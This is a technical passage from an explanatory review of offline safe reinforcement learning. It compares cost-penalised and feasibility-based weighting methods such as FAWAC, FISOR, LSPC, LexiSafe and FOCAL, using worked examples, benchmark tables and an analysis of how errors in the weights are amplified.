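Work on online learning added cost to the exponent. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) derived the same formula with the current policy in place of π_β. Each round starts from the result of the previous one, so the exponential factors can accumulate over many rounds. After every round, the program also runs its policy, measures the cost and adjusts the coefficient on cost.

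Koirala and colleagues moved the formula to the offline setting, where the reference is always π_β. The ideal policy therefore differs from π_β by a single exponential factor, however long training lasts, and there are no new trajectories with which to check whether cost was penalised by the right amount. Keswani and colleagues note that advantage weighting is still a common way to turn learned values into a policy, but they avoid it because errors in the values enter the exponent.

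### A worked example

Suppose the records for a car approaching a bend contain three actions.

| Action | Behaviour probability | Reward advantage | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Steady | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stop | 0.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

With a temperature of 1 and a cost multiplier of 2, the combined advantage is 1 − 2·0.6 = −0.2 for going fast, −0.4 + 2·0.4 = 0.4 for the steady action, and −1.9 + 2·0.9 = −0.1 for stopping. The exponentials are 0.82, 1.49 and 0.90. Multiplying them by the behaviour probabilities gives 0.41, 0.45 and 0.18, and dividing these by their sum gives the new policy. The next table compares three cost multipliers. Its averages are changes from the behaviour policy, whose average advantages are zero.

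| Price ν | Fast | Steady | Stop | Average reward advantage | Average cost advantage | Divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | −1.33 | −0.70 | 0.73 |

If the multiplier on the cost advantage is too high, the policy mostly stops. Raising the multiplier first shifts probability from fast to steady, but the probability of steady peaks at about 50% near a multiplier of 3, and stopping is the most likely action from about 3.8. At high multipliers, the cost advantage dominates the ranking, and stopping has the lowest cost. With a real dataset, the result might be a robot that stands still, which is safe but useless.

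A finite penalty coefficient also never rules out the risky action, because an exponential is always above zero. With a coefficient of 5, the policy still goes fast 1.6% of the time, so the chance that it does so at least once in 100 independent decisions of this kind is about 80%. A coefficient of 10 reduces the probability of going fast to about one in 75,000 per decision, but the probability of the steady action falls to 4%.

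Lowering the temperature is a better way to favour the compromise. With a cost multiplier of 2 and a temperature of 0.1, the policy takes the steady action 99% of the time. The binary filter, applied to the combined advantage, would exclude the fast action at any multiplier above 1.67. Both options depend on ranking the actions correctly, and the actions' combined advantages differ only slightly.

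In the last column, the divergence from the data varies from 0.04 to 0.73 even though the temperature stays at 1, so a fixed temperature does not correspond to a fixed limit on the divergence.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of the coefficient that multiplies cost before it is subtracted from the reward at each step. They used DroneCircle, a task in which a simulated drone earns reward for fast circling and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone, and trained a separate policy for each of five fixed coefficients, the lowest being zero. The results under a cost budget of 5 were as follows.

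| Fixed price | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.90 | 18.18 |
| Second lowest | 0.86 | 16.52 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| Second highest | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Highest | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The second lowest cost coefficient barely affected the cost, while the highest reduced reward without making the policy any safer than the second highest. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's actions to raise their estimated value and penalises departures from the recorded ones. Because this is not weighted cloning, the experiment supports the lesson about cost coefficients but provides little evidence about exponential weights in particular.

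The right cost multiplier also varies between tasks. When Chemingui and colleagues let the program choose among several multipliers during training but capped them at 2, the cost on CarCircle was eight times the budget. On AntCircle, the same cap was safe, and higher caps only reduced the reward. Finding the right fixed multiplier by trial would mean running each candidate policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

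### Two ways to set the price

Koirala and colleagues call their method FAWAC and offer two versions of it. (A third, FAWAC-T, leaves reward out of the exponent and is intended for datasets dominated by unsafe runs.)

FAWAC-M learns a separate Lagrange multiplier, ν(s), for each state. A second neural network outputs ν(s) and is trained to minimise ν(s)(κ − V_c(s)), so the multiplier rises in states whose cost value V_c(s) exceeds the limit κ and falls towards zero in the others. ν(s) is capped at 20.

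FAWAC-P uses a fixed penalty ν̂, also set to 20, and switches it on only where the expected cost reaches the limit. Its weight is

w(s,a) = exp((A_r(s,a) − ν̂ · 1(V_c(s) ≥ κ) · A_c(s,a)) / λ)

The term 1(V_c(s) ≥ κ) equals 1 when V_c(s) ≥ κ and 0 otherwise, so cost does not affect the weight below the limit. If the three-action state were just below the limit, the policy at a temperature of 1 would go fast 85% of the time. Just above it, even a penalty of 5 would reduce this to 2%.

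For a fixed cost value, the loss in FAWAC-M is smallest with a cost multiplier of zero when V_c(s) is below κ, and with the multiplier at its ceiling when V_c(s) is above κ. A perfectly trained multiplier network would therefore produce almost the same switch as FAWAC-P. FAWAC learns its cost values with a version of implicit Q-learning, which uses only recorded actions, so these values do not respond to changes in the policy. This rules out the feedback that could in theory produce moderate multipliers, where a higher multiplier makes the policy safer, which lowers V_c(s) and in turn the multiplier. Any moderate multipliers probably reflect incomplete training or the network's tendency to give similar states similar multipliers.

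For the same reason, the switch can come too late. The cost value V_c(s) estimates the future cost if the car later behaves like the less costly drivers in the data. But the learned policy ignores cost wherever the penalty is off, so its future cost may be higher than V_c(s).

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to FAWAC that shares several of its authors, trains the policy in two phases. The first uses weights that depend only on cost, and the second continues training the same network with exponential weights that combine reward and cost. Weighted cloning has only one ideal policy for given weights, so a second phase that runs to convergence should reach the same policy whatever the first phase did. Protection against cost then depends on how heavily the second phase's weights penalise it.

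Yang and colleagues raise the multiplier on cost when the policy's estimated cost exceeds the budget and lower it otherwise. With a single type of cost, they suggest computing the estimate from a random batch of the dataset. This measures the cost of the behaviour policy rather than the new one, so if the recorded trajectories exceed the budget on average, the multiplier will keep rising even after the new policy has become safe.

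### Results on six tasks

Koirala and colleagues tested both versions of FAWAC on six of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, leaving out the two with the Ant robot. They averaged the results over budgets of 10, 20 and 40 and over three random seeds, with 20 test episodes per seed.

| Task | Reward, FAWAC-M | Reward, FAWAC-P | Cost, FAWAC-M | Cost, FAWAC-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
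| CarRun | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| CarCircle | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| DroneCircle | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Plain cloning of the same data averaged a reward of 0.66 at a cost of 3.17. The weights cut the average cost from about three times the budget to about a fifth of it, and FAWAC-P's reward was only about a tenth lower than cloning's. Koirala and colleagues were surprised that FAWAC-P, the simpler version, did better than FAWAC-M. Its higher average reward comes entirely from the three circling tasks, and FAWAC-M earned slightly more on the running tasks. On BallCircle, FAWAC-P earned more reward but had seven times FAWAC-M's cost.

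All the averages in the table are below 1, but some may include violations of the tightest budget. Koirala and colleagues report a single training limit of κ = 7.32 on the discounted cost, which suggests that they used the same policies for all three test budgets. If so, a normalised cost of 0.78 corresponds to about 13 per episode, a third more than the budget of 10. By the same calculation, FAWAC-M exceeds that budget by about 30% on BallRun.

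Koirala and colleagues chose a penalty of 20 and a temperature of 2, but also tested other values. Lowering either the penalty or the temperature tended to improve the reward slightly but could raise the cost. The formula predicts this for the penalty, but the effect of the temperature depends on whether the penalty is on. In the three-action example, lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 raises the probability of going fast from 72% to 85% without a penalty, but reduces it from 12% to 2% with a penalty of 5. The higher costs at lower temperatures may therefore come from states where the penalty was off, although errors in the advantages could have the same effect.

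### What the theory assumes

The derivation requires a feasible starting policy. Koirala and colleagues call a state feasible if some policy can keep its expected discounted cost within κ, even if violations occur, which is a looser definition than the one used in reachability analysis. The starting policy must meet this limit in every recorded state and stay within the allowed distance of the behaviour policy. The obvious candidate, a cloned policy, averaged three times the cost budget on these six tasks. A safer policy may exist near the data, but the method has no step for finding one before training.

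Koirala and colleagues also assume that every state in the dataset is feasible, and they acknowledge that this may not hold. A dataset with crashes will usually contain states from which a crash is already unavoidable. In a state where no policy can meet the cost limit, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is infinite, but the method caps it at 20. The weights may still be useful there, because a high multiplier favours the recorded action with the lowest cost. But the formula no longer solves the stated problem, so its guarantee does not apply.

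Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. For the ideal policy π*, Koirala and colleagues derive the bound

average of V_c over the recorded states ≤ κ + 2√(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all recorded states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The last term limits how far the policy can exceed κ. It is twice as large as the corresponding term in the online method of Zhang and colleagues. Online, the distance limit applies directly between the old and new policies. Offline, it applies between each of them and the behaviour policy, so the two distances add up.

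The policy in the example with a price of 2 has a divergence of 0.039 and an average cost advantage of −0.093. If δ were 0.039, ε_c were 0.093 and γ were 0.99, the bound would allow the policy's discounted cost to exceed κ by about 510. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an endless episode cannot exceed 100, so the bound would be uninformative. With γ = 0.9, the permitted excess would be about 4.7, and the maximum discounted cost would be 10. Because ε_c is an absolute value, the bound also becomes looser when the new policy is much safer than the old one, as it is here.

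Another gap in the proof is that it limits the distance between the policies only in recorded states, while the inequality it builds on requires that limit in the states the current policy visits. If small mistakes lead the policy away from the data, the proof does not limit the cost. The bound also applies to the ideal policy with exact advantages, so it does not account for errors in the estimated values or in the network that imitates that policy.

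Yang and colleagues derive a bound that does include estimation error. The permitted excess again grows with 1/(1 − γ)², but it shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Halving the excess therefore takes four times as much data, and doubling the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) takes sixteen times as much for the same accuracy. The bound assumes that every policy under consideration visits each state-action pair at most a fixed multiple of how often the pair appears in the dataset. It covers only the policy from the end of the cost-only phase. For the second phase, which produces the final policy, they prove a bound on lost reward and assume that the safety learned earlier persists.

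## Weights that put safety before reward

A weight that adds reward and cost advantages needs a coefficient to trade one against the other, and if that coefficient is finite, a large enough reward can outweigh a safety violation. The alternative is to rank safety above reward, so that reward only affects the choice among safe actions. FISOR (Zheng et al.) builds this ranking into the weight itself, while two related methods, LSPC and LexiSafe, apply it in two stages of training.

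### FISOR's weight

FISOR uses a different rule for feasible states, from which some policy can avoid every future violation, and for infeasible ones:

w(s,a) = exp(α₁ A_r(s,a))  if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s,a) ≤ 0

w(s,a) = 0  if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s,a) > 0

w(s,a) = exp(−α₂ A_h(s,a))  if V_h(s) > 0

V_h and Q_h are the feasible values of the state and the action, and A_h = Q_h − V_h is the hazard advantage. The constants α₁ and α₂ are inverse temperatures, so higher values make the weights sharper. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 3 and α₂ to 5 on every task.

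In a feasible state, unsafe actions get no weight and safe actions are weighted by reward alone. In an infeasible state, where no policy can avoid a violation, actions with a lower hazard get more weight, regardless of reward.

In the previous section's example of a car approaching a bend, FISOR gives the fast action a weight of zero if the state is feasible but going fast makes a crash unavoidable. With α₁ = 1, the policy takes the steady action 87% of the time and stops 13% of the time. With α₁ = 3, it takes the steady action 99% of the time. When the weight subtracted cost from reward, the policy still took the fast action 39% of the time with a multiplier of 2, and it stopped 63% of the time with a multiplier of 5. FISOR removes the fast action without pushing the policy towards stopping, because making a safe action safer doesn't increase its weight.

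### Why no cost price is needed

The weight solves two separate problems. In a feasible state, the policy should

maximise Σ_a π(a|s) A_r(s,a)  subject to  π(a|s) = 0 wherever Q_h(s,a) > 0,  and  D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε

In an infeasible state, it should

maximise −Σ_a π(a|s) A_h(s,a)  subject to  D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε

FAWAC limits the average cost. A policy can stay within that limit by mixing high-cost and harmless actions, and the cost multiplier determines the mix. FISOR's safety condition applies to each action separately, so excluding the forbidden actions satisfies it. For the remaining actions, the Lagrangian needs only a multiplier μ for the distance from the data and another that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) exp(A_r(s,a)/μ), with α₁ = 1/μ. The same steps with −A_h in place of A_r give the rule for infeasible states. Reward and hazard never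 appear in the same exponent, so there is no need to choose how much weight to give one relative to the other.

Checking only the next action is enough to keep the policy safe at every later step. If Q_h(s,a) ≤ 0, the next state is feasible, so it also has an allowed action, and the same reasoning applies at each step after that. This holds only if the values are exact and the data cover every state the policy visits. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition is easy to meet offline, and FISOR's average cost was zero, to two decimals, on only 7 of 26 tasks.

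They also tested a method adapted from online learning by adding an imitation term. It uses the feasible value but keeps a learned multiplier. On BulletSafetyGym, it averaged a reward of −0.08 and 17 times the cost budget, while FISOR averaged 0.39 and a tenth of the budget. The multiplier may not be the only cause of this gap, because the adapted method also learns its policy and values together, whereas FISOR learns the values first.

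Separating the goals has its own drawback. The reward advantage comes from implicit Q-learning on all the data, which calculates values as if later actions were chosen only for reward. Suppose one safe road leads to a place where a dangerous manoeuvre gives a reward of 10 and safe driving gives 1, while another leads to a safe reward of 5. FISOR's weights favour the first road because its value includes the 10, even though the policy may never perform the manoeuvre. Zheng and colleagues prove that choosing the highest advantage in each state maximises total reward, but the proof does not apply once safety rules out some actions. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention another approach that stops reward values from passing backwards through unsafe transitions, which would address this problem.

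### What the weights do in infeasible states

The rule for infeasible states is meant to limit violations, but on DSRL it can do little more than delay them. The hazard in DSRL is either −1 or 25, so with exact, undiscounted values, every action in an infeasible state has a hazard value of 25. All hazard advantages are then zero, all weights are 1, and the policy copies the data.

Discounting creates some differences between the weights of actions. With γ = 0.99, an unavoidable violation four steps away has a hazard about 0.25 lower than one three steps away, so an action that delays the violation from three steps to four gets about 3.5 times the weight. In a state that already breaks the rule, the update gives every action a hazard of 25, so the weights do not favour leaving. In the small navigation task of Zheng and colleagues, agents that started in infeasible states escaped first and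 then headed for the goal. But the hazard function in that task measured the distance to the obstacles, which carries more information than DSRL's cost labels.

The rule is probably most useful in states that look infeasible but aren't. As described in the section on scoring, a state where half the recorded actions are safe can have an estimated value of 1.6. The safe actions then have a hazard advantage of −2.6 and the unsafe ones 23.4, so the policy almost always chooses a safe action, though it ignores reward.

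### Training a diffusion policy

A diffusion model generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To train it, FISOR takes a recorded action a and mixes it with noise z:

ã = m_t a + σ_t z

The numbers m_t and σ_t set how much of the action and how much noise remain at step t. A network z_θ then estimates the noise from the mixture, the state and the step. FISOR multiplies the usual squared error by the weight:

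minimise the average of w(s,a) · ‖z − z_θ(ã, s, t)‖²

A record with a weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies, and one with a weight of zero has no effect. The network therefore learns as if the dataset came from the target policy, which is π_β(a|s)·w(s,a) after normalisation. Zheng and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model samples from exactly this policy. A common alternative is to train a model on the unweighted data and steer it with a second network. This is harder to train because the second network has to judge actions at every noise level.

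The diffusion model matters because a single bell curve, or Gaussian, can undo the effect of the weights. In the earlier example of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side, suppose the steering value is −1 in half the safe records and +1 in the other half, while a value of 0 hits the obstacle. Giving collisions zero weight removes them all from the training data, but the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so 38% of its actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

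When the policy runs, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard. If 80% of the candidates were unsafe and the draws were independent, all 16 would be unsafe only about 3% of the time. But this protection depends on the hazard estimates, and picking the lowest estimate tends to select actions whose hazard is underestimated. This selection step also ignores reward, even when all 16 candidates are safe. On the task CarPush1, Zheng and colleagues found that generating more candidates made the policy more cautious but had little effect on whether it stayed within budget.

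### Removing parts of the method

Zheng and colleagues tested two reduced versions of FISOR on six navigation tasks. One gave every record from an infeasible state a weight of zero, and the other replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy. The table gives normalised costs for a budget of 10 and includes plain cloning from their main experiment for comparison.

| Task | FISOR | No infeasible-state weights | Gaussian policy | Plain cloning |
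|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 | 6.19 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 | 4.47 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.97 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 | 1.54 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 | 3.30 |

Each reduced version stayed within budget on only one task. Without the infeasible-state weights, the average cost was 4.1 times the budget, higher than the 3.6 times for plain cloning. A policy with no training in infeasible states has to extrapolate to them, and bad actions are most likely to do harm there.

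The test shows that the policy needs to learn from infeasible states, but not that it needs this particular weight. Setting the weight to 1 instead of 0 would have tested whether favouring lower hazards is better than plain imitation. The Gaussian version is better evidence for the full method's type of policy, since nothing else changed. Its average cost was 2.3 times the budget, compared with about half the budget for the full method.

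The weight also works without reward labels. For datasets of high-reward driving that lacked them, Zheng and colleagues gave safe actions in feasible states a weight of 1 and kept the other two rules. The resulting policy imitated the skilled driving while avoiding unsafe outcomes, and did better than cloning with a fixed or an adaptive cost penalty.

### LSPC: learning a safe range of actions

In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present LSPC, a method that first learns to generate low-cost actions and then looks for high-reward ones among them. LSPC uses a conditional variational autoencoder. The encoder turns a state and action into a code of 32 numbers, and the decoder turns the state and code back into an action. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so codes near zero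 should decode to typical actions.

In the autoencoder's loss, each recorded pair has the weight exp(−λA_c), where λ is an inverse temperature, so the decoder learns mainly from actions with a low cost value. Another network then learns to choose a code for each state, using the weight exp(ζA_r), where ζ is the inverse temperature for reward. The decoder stays fixed during this step, and every number in the code must lie between −ε and ε. The LSPC-O version uses this network, while the more cautious LSPC-S draws a random code from the permitted range.

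Cost and reward are in separate exponents, so LSPC has no cost multiplier. The width ε has a similar effect, though, because a wider range allows more reward and more cost. Koirala and colleagues generally set ε to 0.25, but raise it to 0.6 for LSPC-O on all but one of the BulletSafetyGym tasks to improve its reward. Someone without a simulator would have to choose ε without seeing the resulting costs.

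The order of the stages matters. Koirala and colleagues reversed them on a running task, training the autoencoder for reward and the code-choosing network for low cost. With a narrow range of codes, the network could not reduce cost much. Widening the range lowered the cost but also the reward. The more important goal should come first, because the later stage can choose only among the actions that the earlier one makes available.

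*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* classes LSPC with FISOR as a method for hard constraints, which allow no violations. That seems too generous, because an exponential weight is never zero and the decoder can still learn costly actions. Koirala and colleagues add a cutoff only on MetaDrive, where transitions with a cost value above 0.02 get zero weight. They also acknowledge that the search for reward can exploit decoder errors and find codes that produce unsafe actions. On BulletSafetyGym, the average normalised cost rose from 0.04 for LSPC-S to 0.20 for LSPC-O, while the reward rose from 0.32 to 0.54.

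The guarantee concerns expected cost, and the permitted excess over the budget is

2C_m/(1 − γ)² · (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2))

C_m is the largest cost of a single step. The divergence ε₁ measures how far the learned safe policy is from the final policy, and ε₂ measures how far it is from the optimal policy. If both are 0.02, C_m is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound permits an excess of 4,000, which is uninformative because the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Koirala and colleagues also derive a bound whose excess shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided some of the data are safe. But their proof drops the ratio between how often the optimal policy and the data visit each state, on the grounds that this ratio averages 1. That argument can fail when the policies differ most in states that are rare in the data.

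### LexiSafe: one network, two phases

LexiSafe takes its name from lexicographic order, in which a lower-priority goal counts only after the higher ones have been met. Yang and colleagues seek the highest-reward policy within the cost budget, which is the usual constrained problem. Their method differs in its two-phase training, described in the previous section. The first phase uses the weight exp(−β_c A_c) and the second uses exp(β_r A_r − λA_c), where β_c and β_r are inverse temperatures. The cost term in the second weight keeps the network from forgetting what it learned about safety, but it also brings back a cost multiplier, λ.

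The published algorithm runs both phases in every training step instead of finishing one before starting the other. If both updates have the same size, the network effectively learns from the sum of the two weights. In the three-action example, with β_c = β_r = 1 and λ = 2, the policy would still go fast 30% of the time. The algorithm therefore balances safety against reward rather than putting safety strictly first, and the cost guarantee covers only the policy from the cost phase.

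Yang and colleagues report that LexiSafe averaged a reward of 0.61 at a cost of 0.50 on seven BulletSafetyGym tasks, compared with 0.54 and 0.23 for LSPC-O. LexiSafe used more of the cost budget to earn more reward, as one would expect from a method that still trades safety against reward.

The ordering is more distinctive when there are several kinds of cost. In a driving task, Yang and colleagues trained one policy to reduce crashes first, then speeding, and then to seek reward. They trained another to reduce speeding before crashes. In both cases the costs fell in the chosen order and stayed within their limits while the reward rose. A policy trained on reward minus a weighted sum of the costs did not become comparably safe, even when the weight on crashes was 5,000. However, the weight on speeding stayed at 1, while LexiSafe could adjust a multiplier for each cost. The methods therefore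 differed in whether the multipliers were adjustable as well as in whether the training was ordered.

### When the feasibility boundary is wrong

FISOR's hard cutoff avoids a cost multiplier, but it makes the policy depend on the sign of an estimate. If the fast action's hazard in the example were mistakenly estimated as slightly below zero, its weight would jump from 0 to exp(3), or about 20. The policy would then choose the fast action 99% of the time instead of never. Choosing among 16 candidates offers little protection, because all of them would be fast about 87% of the time, and the choice relies on the same faulty estimate. With a cost penalty in the exponent, the weight changes gradually with the cost advantage, so a small error doesn't cause such a jump.

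Keswani and colleagues, who estimate hazards in the same way as FISOR, report that their estimates class a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. The opposite error, classing safe actions as unsafe, reduces reward because the policy never learns those actions. Wang and Zhang compared FISOR's boundary with a numerical solution for a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle with a limited turning rate, and found that FISOR's threshold of zero marked a large part of the feasible region as infeasible.

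Koirala and colleagues consider FISOR excessively conservative. Their strongest evidence is a medium-difficulty MetaDrive task with dense traffic, where LSPC-O earned a reward of 0.93 at a normalised cost of 0.01, and FISOR earned 0.49 at 0.12 under the same budgets. FISOR was therefore no safer on this task, despite its lower reward. LSPC also uses a cutoff on MetaDrive, so the use of a cutoff probably does not explain the difference. The cause may be where FISOR places its boundary, or that it chooses the lowest-hazard candidate regardless of reward.

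One remedy is to increase caution gradually near the boundary. Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's division between feasible and infeasible states but vary the policy's randomness with the estimated hazard. The policy draws from its full range of actions when far from danger, and keeps to the most typical actions as the state's hazard value approaches zero, which marks the boundary.

Wang and Zhang instead change how the boundary between safe and unsafe states is learned. They start with all states that satisfy the safety rule, then repeatedly remove those that, according to the data, have too low a chance of a safe step to a state still in the set. The training labels are always 0 or 1, so discounting cannot shrink the difference between safe and unsafe states. A state removed by mistake cannot return, and removing it can cause states that lead to it to be removed too. The method therefore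 protects states that begin a long enough safe run in the data. They prove that the learned set contains only safe states if transitions are deterministic and estimation errors are small enough. At run time, they use the set to check the actions of a policy trained separately by behaviour cloning, so mistakes in the boundary do not affect which actions the policy learns.

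## How the weights magnify errors in the scores

When the feasibility boundary is misplaced, a recorded action can be weighted by the wrong rule, but errors in the advantages distort the weights even when the boundary is right. Nearly all the weights described so far are exponentials of an estimated advantage, so an error added to the advantage multiplies the weight by some factor.

### How an error grows

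If A is the true advantage, ε the error in its estimate and τ the temperature, the weight is

exp((A + ε)/τ) = exp(A/τ) · exp(ε/τ)

Overestimating the advantage by 2τ multiplies the weight by 7.4, and underestimating it by the same amount divides the weight by 7.4. These errors do not cancel out, because a weight has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero. If both errors are equally likely, the weight averages about 3.8 times its correct value.

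Keswani and colleagues calculate the effect of an error that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a true weight of 1, the estimated weight has

average = exp(μ/τ + σ²/2τ²)

variance = exp(2μ/τ + σ²/τ²) · (exp(σ²/τ²) − 1)

With no bias (μ = 0), the average weight is too high by a factor of exp(σ²/2τ²). The table shows how quickly this factor grows. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted dataset, as a share of the dataset's size. This share is exp(−σ²/τ²), assuming that all recorded actions are equally good and only noise makes their weights differ.

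| σ/τ | Average weight | Standard deviation of the weight | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 78% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.2 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 11% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 54 | 1.8% |

Common settings can produce high ratios from small errors. FAWAC with a penalty of 20 and a temperature of 2 multiplies errors in the cost advantage by 10 in the exponent, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 already gives a ratio of 1. FISOR multiplies the hazard advantage by 5 in infeasible states, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a ratio of 2, even though 0.4 is small compared with the hazards' range of −1 to 25.

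Deliberate pessimism only partly helps. If the estimates were too low by σ²/(2τ) on average, the average weight would be correct, but at σ/τ = 2 the standard deviation of the weight would still be 7.3 times the true weight.

Score errors change the ideal policy only when they inflate some actions' weights more than others, since only the ratios within a state matter. This happens when the data determine some actions' values less precisely than others. Suppose two actions are equally good, but σ/τ is 0.5 for the common one and 2 for the rare one, which makes up 5% of the records. If the errors vary independently across many similar states, the network learns from the average weights, and the rare action's probability rises from 5% to about 26%. The data also contain the least evidence about the dangers of rare actions.

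Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, consider the worst case instead of the average. If no action's estimated value is off by more than ε, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting policy and the one that perfect values would give is at most 2ε/τ. They also bound the total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, by ½(exp(2ε/τ) − 1). Total variation never exceeds 1, so this bound is uninformative once ε is more than about 0.55τ. Opposite errors of size ε in the values of two actions can multiply the odds between them by up to exp(2ε/τ). When ε equals τ, that is enough to turn equal probabilities for the two actions into 88% and 12%.

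A higher temperature reduces all these effects but brings the policy closer to plain cloning. Dong and colleagues conclude that no fixed temperature can both exploit accurate values and protect against inaccurate ones. Their method adjusts a similar setting during training to keep the policy's divergence from its starting point within a chosen limit.

Large weights can cause overfitting even when the advantages are correct. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, give the example of one record with a weight of e¹⁰ among others with e², which makes it count as much as almost 3,000 of the others. On a small maze dataset, very uneven weights led to severe overfitting, meaning that the policy matched its training records much better than held-out ones. The weights can also have no effect. Because they are all positive, a flexible network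 that never sees the same state twice can memorise every recorded action, which gives the same policy as cloning without weights.

### Clipping and its price

The usual remedy is to cap the weight. Zheng and colleagues cap it at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. In the example with a true weight of 1 and a ratio of 2, a cap of 100 lowers the weight's standard deviation from 54 to about 14. The average falls only from 7.4 to 5.6, because most of the inflation comes from weights below the cap.

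The drawback is that all actions at the ceiling get the same weight. At FISOR's settings, a reward advantage of 1.54 reaches the ceiling, so an advantage of 5 gets no more weight. In infeasible states, any action whose hazard is at least 1.0 below the state's value gets the maximum weight of 150. In the earlier example, where half the recorded actions were safe, the state had an estimated value of 1.6. In such a state, an action with no risk has a hazard of −1, and one with a 6% chance of a violation has a hazard of about 0.56, so both get a weight of 150. Without the ceiling, the risk-free action would have about 2,400 times the weight of the other. Clipping therefore removes a distinction that matters for safety, though a factor of 2,400 would make the policy depend heavily on small errors in the scores.

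The same trade-off arises with importance weights, which divide an action's probability under a new policy by its probability under the old one. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves a bound in which clipping reduces the variance term but adds a bias that grows with the share of weights above the ceiling. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that results are sensitive to the choice of ceiling and proposes a smooth correction instead of clipping. For exponential weights, the simplest smooth correction is to raise each weight to a power below one, which is the same as raising the temperature.

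Some implementations instead divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its training batch. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this introduces bias and more variance than sampling records in proportion to their weights, which it suggests doing instead. But sampling this way does not correct errors in the advantages, so a record with an inflated weight is drawn too often.

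### FOCAL: moving the action instead of weighting it

Keswani and colleagues avoid the exponential altogether. Their method, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states but shifts each recorded action slightly in the direction that the value estimates favour. The policy is an autoencoder of the same kind as LSPC's, and â is its reconstruction of a recorded action a. For a safe action in a feasible state, training minimises

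‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s,â)

and for an unsafe action in an infeasible state, it minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s,â)

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the recorded action, while the second term moves it towards higher reward or lower hazard. As in FISOR, no record is used for both goals, so FOCAL needs no cost multiplier.

Like FISOR, FOCAL leaves out unsafe actions in feasible states. It also leaves out contradictory pairs, in which the state is infeasible but the action is safe. On AntVelocity, these pairs made up less than 5% of each batch, and including them hardly changed the results.

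Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero shows where training aims:

â* = a + (λ_r/2) · ∇Q_r(s,â*)

The gradient ∇Q_r is the slope of the estimated reward value as the action changes. FOCAL sets λ_r to 2.5 divided by the average size of the reward values in the batch, so an average of 25 gives λ_r = 0.1. If the slope is 2, the target lies 0.1 from the recorded action, but if the slope is estimated as 3 instead, the target lies 0.15 away. The error in the target is proportional to the error in the slope, and no record can dominate the others through an exponential weight.

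### The ablation on two tasks

To compare the two ways of learning a policy, Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's gradient terms with exponential weights, clipped as in FISOR. They kept the value estimates, the choice of records and the run-time procedure the same. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the weighted version's cost swung more during training and crossed the limit several times, while the gradient version's cost stayed below it. These swings matter offline because nobody can measure the policy's cost to decide when to stop training.

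The test covers only two tasks, with three training runs each, and does not isolate the amplification of errors. FISOR uses the same kind of clipped weights, yet its final policies had no cost on either task in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, so clipped weights can produce safe policies there. Unlike FOCAL, FISOR uses a diffusion model. It also always chooses the candidate action with the lowest hazard, whereas FOCAL chooses the one with the highest reward among those it estimates to be safe. Either difference could explain why the weights did worse in FOCAL.

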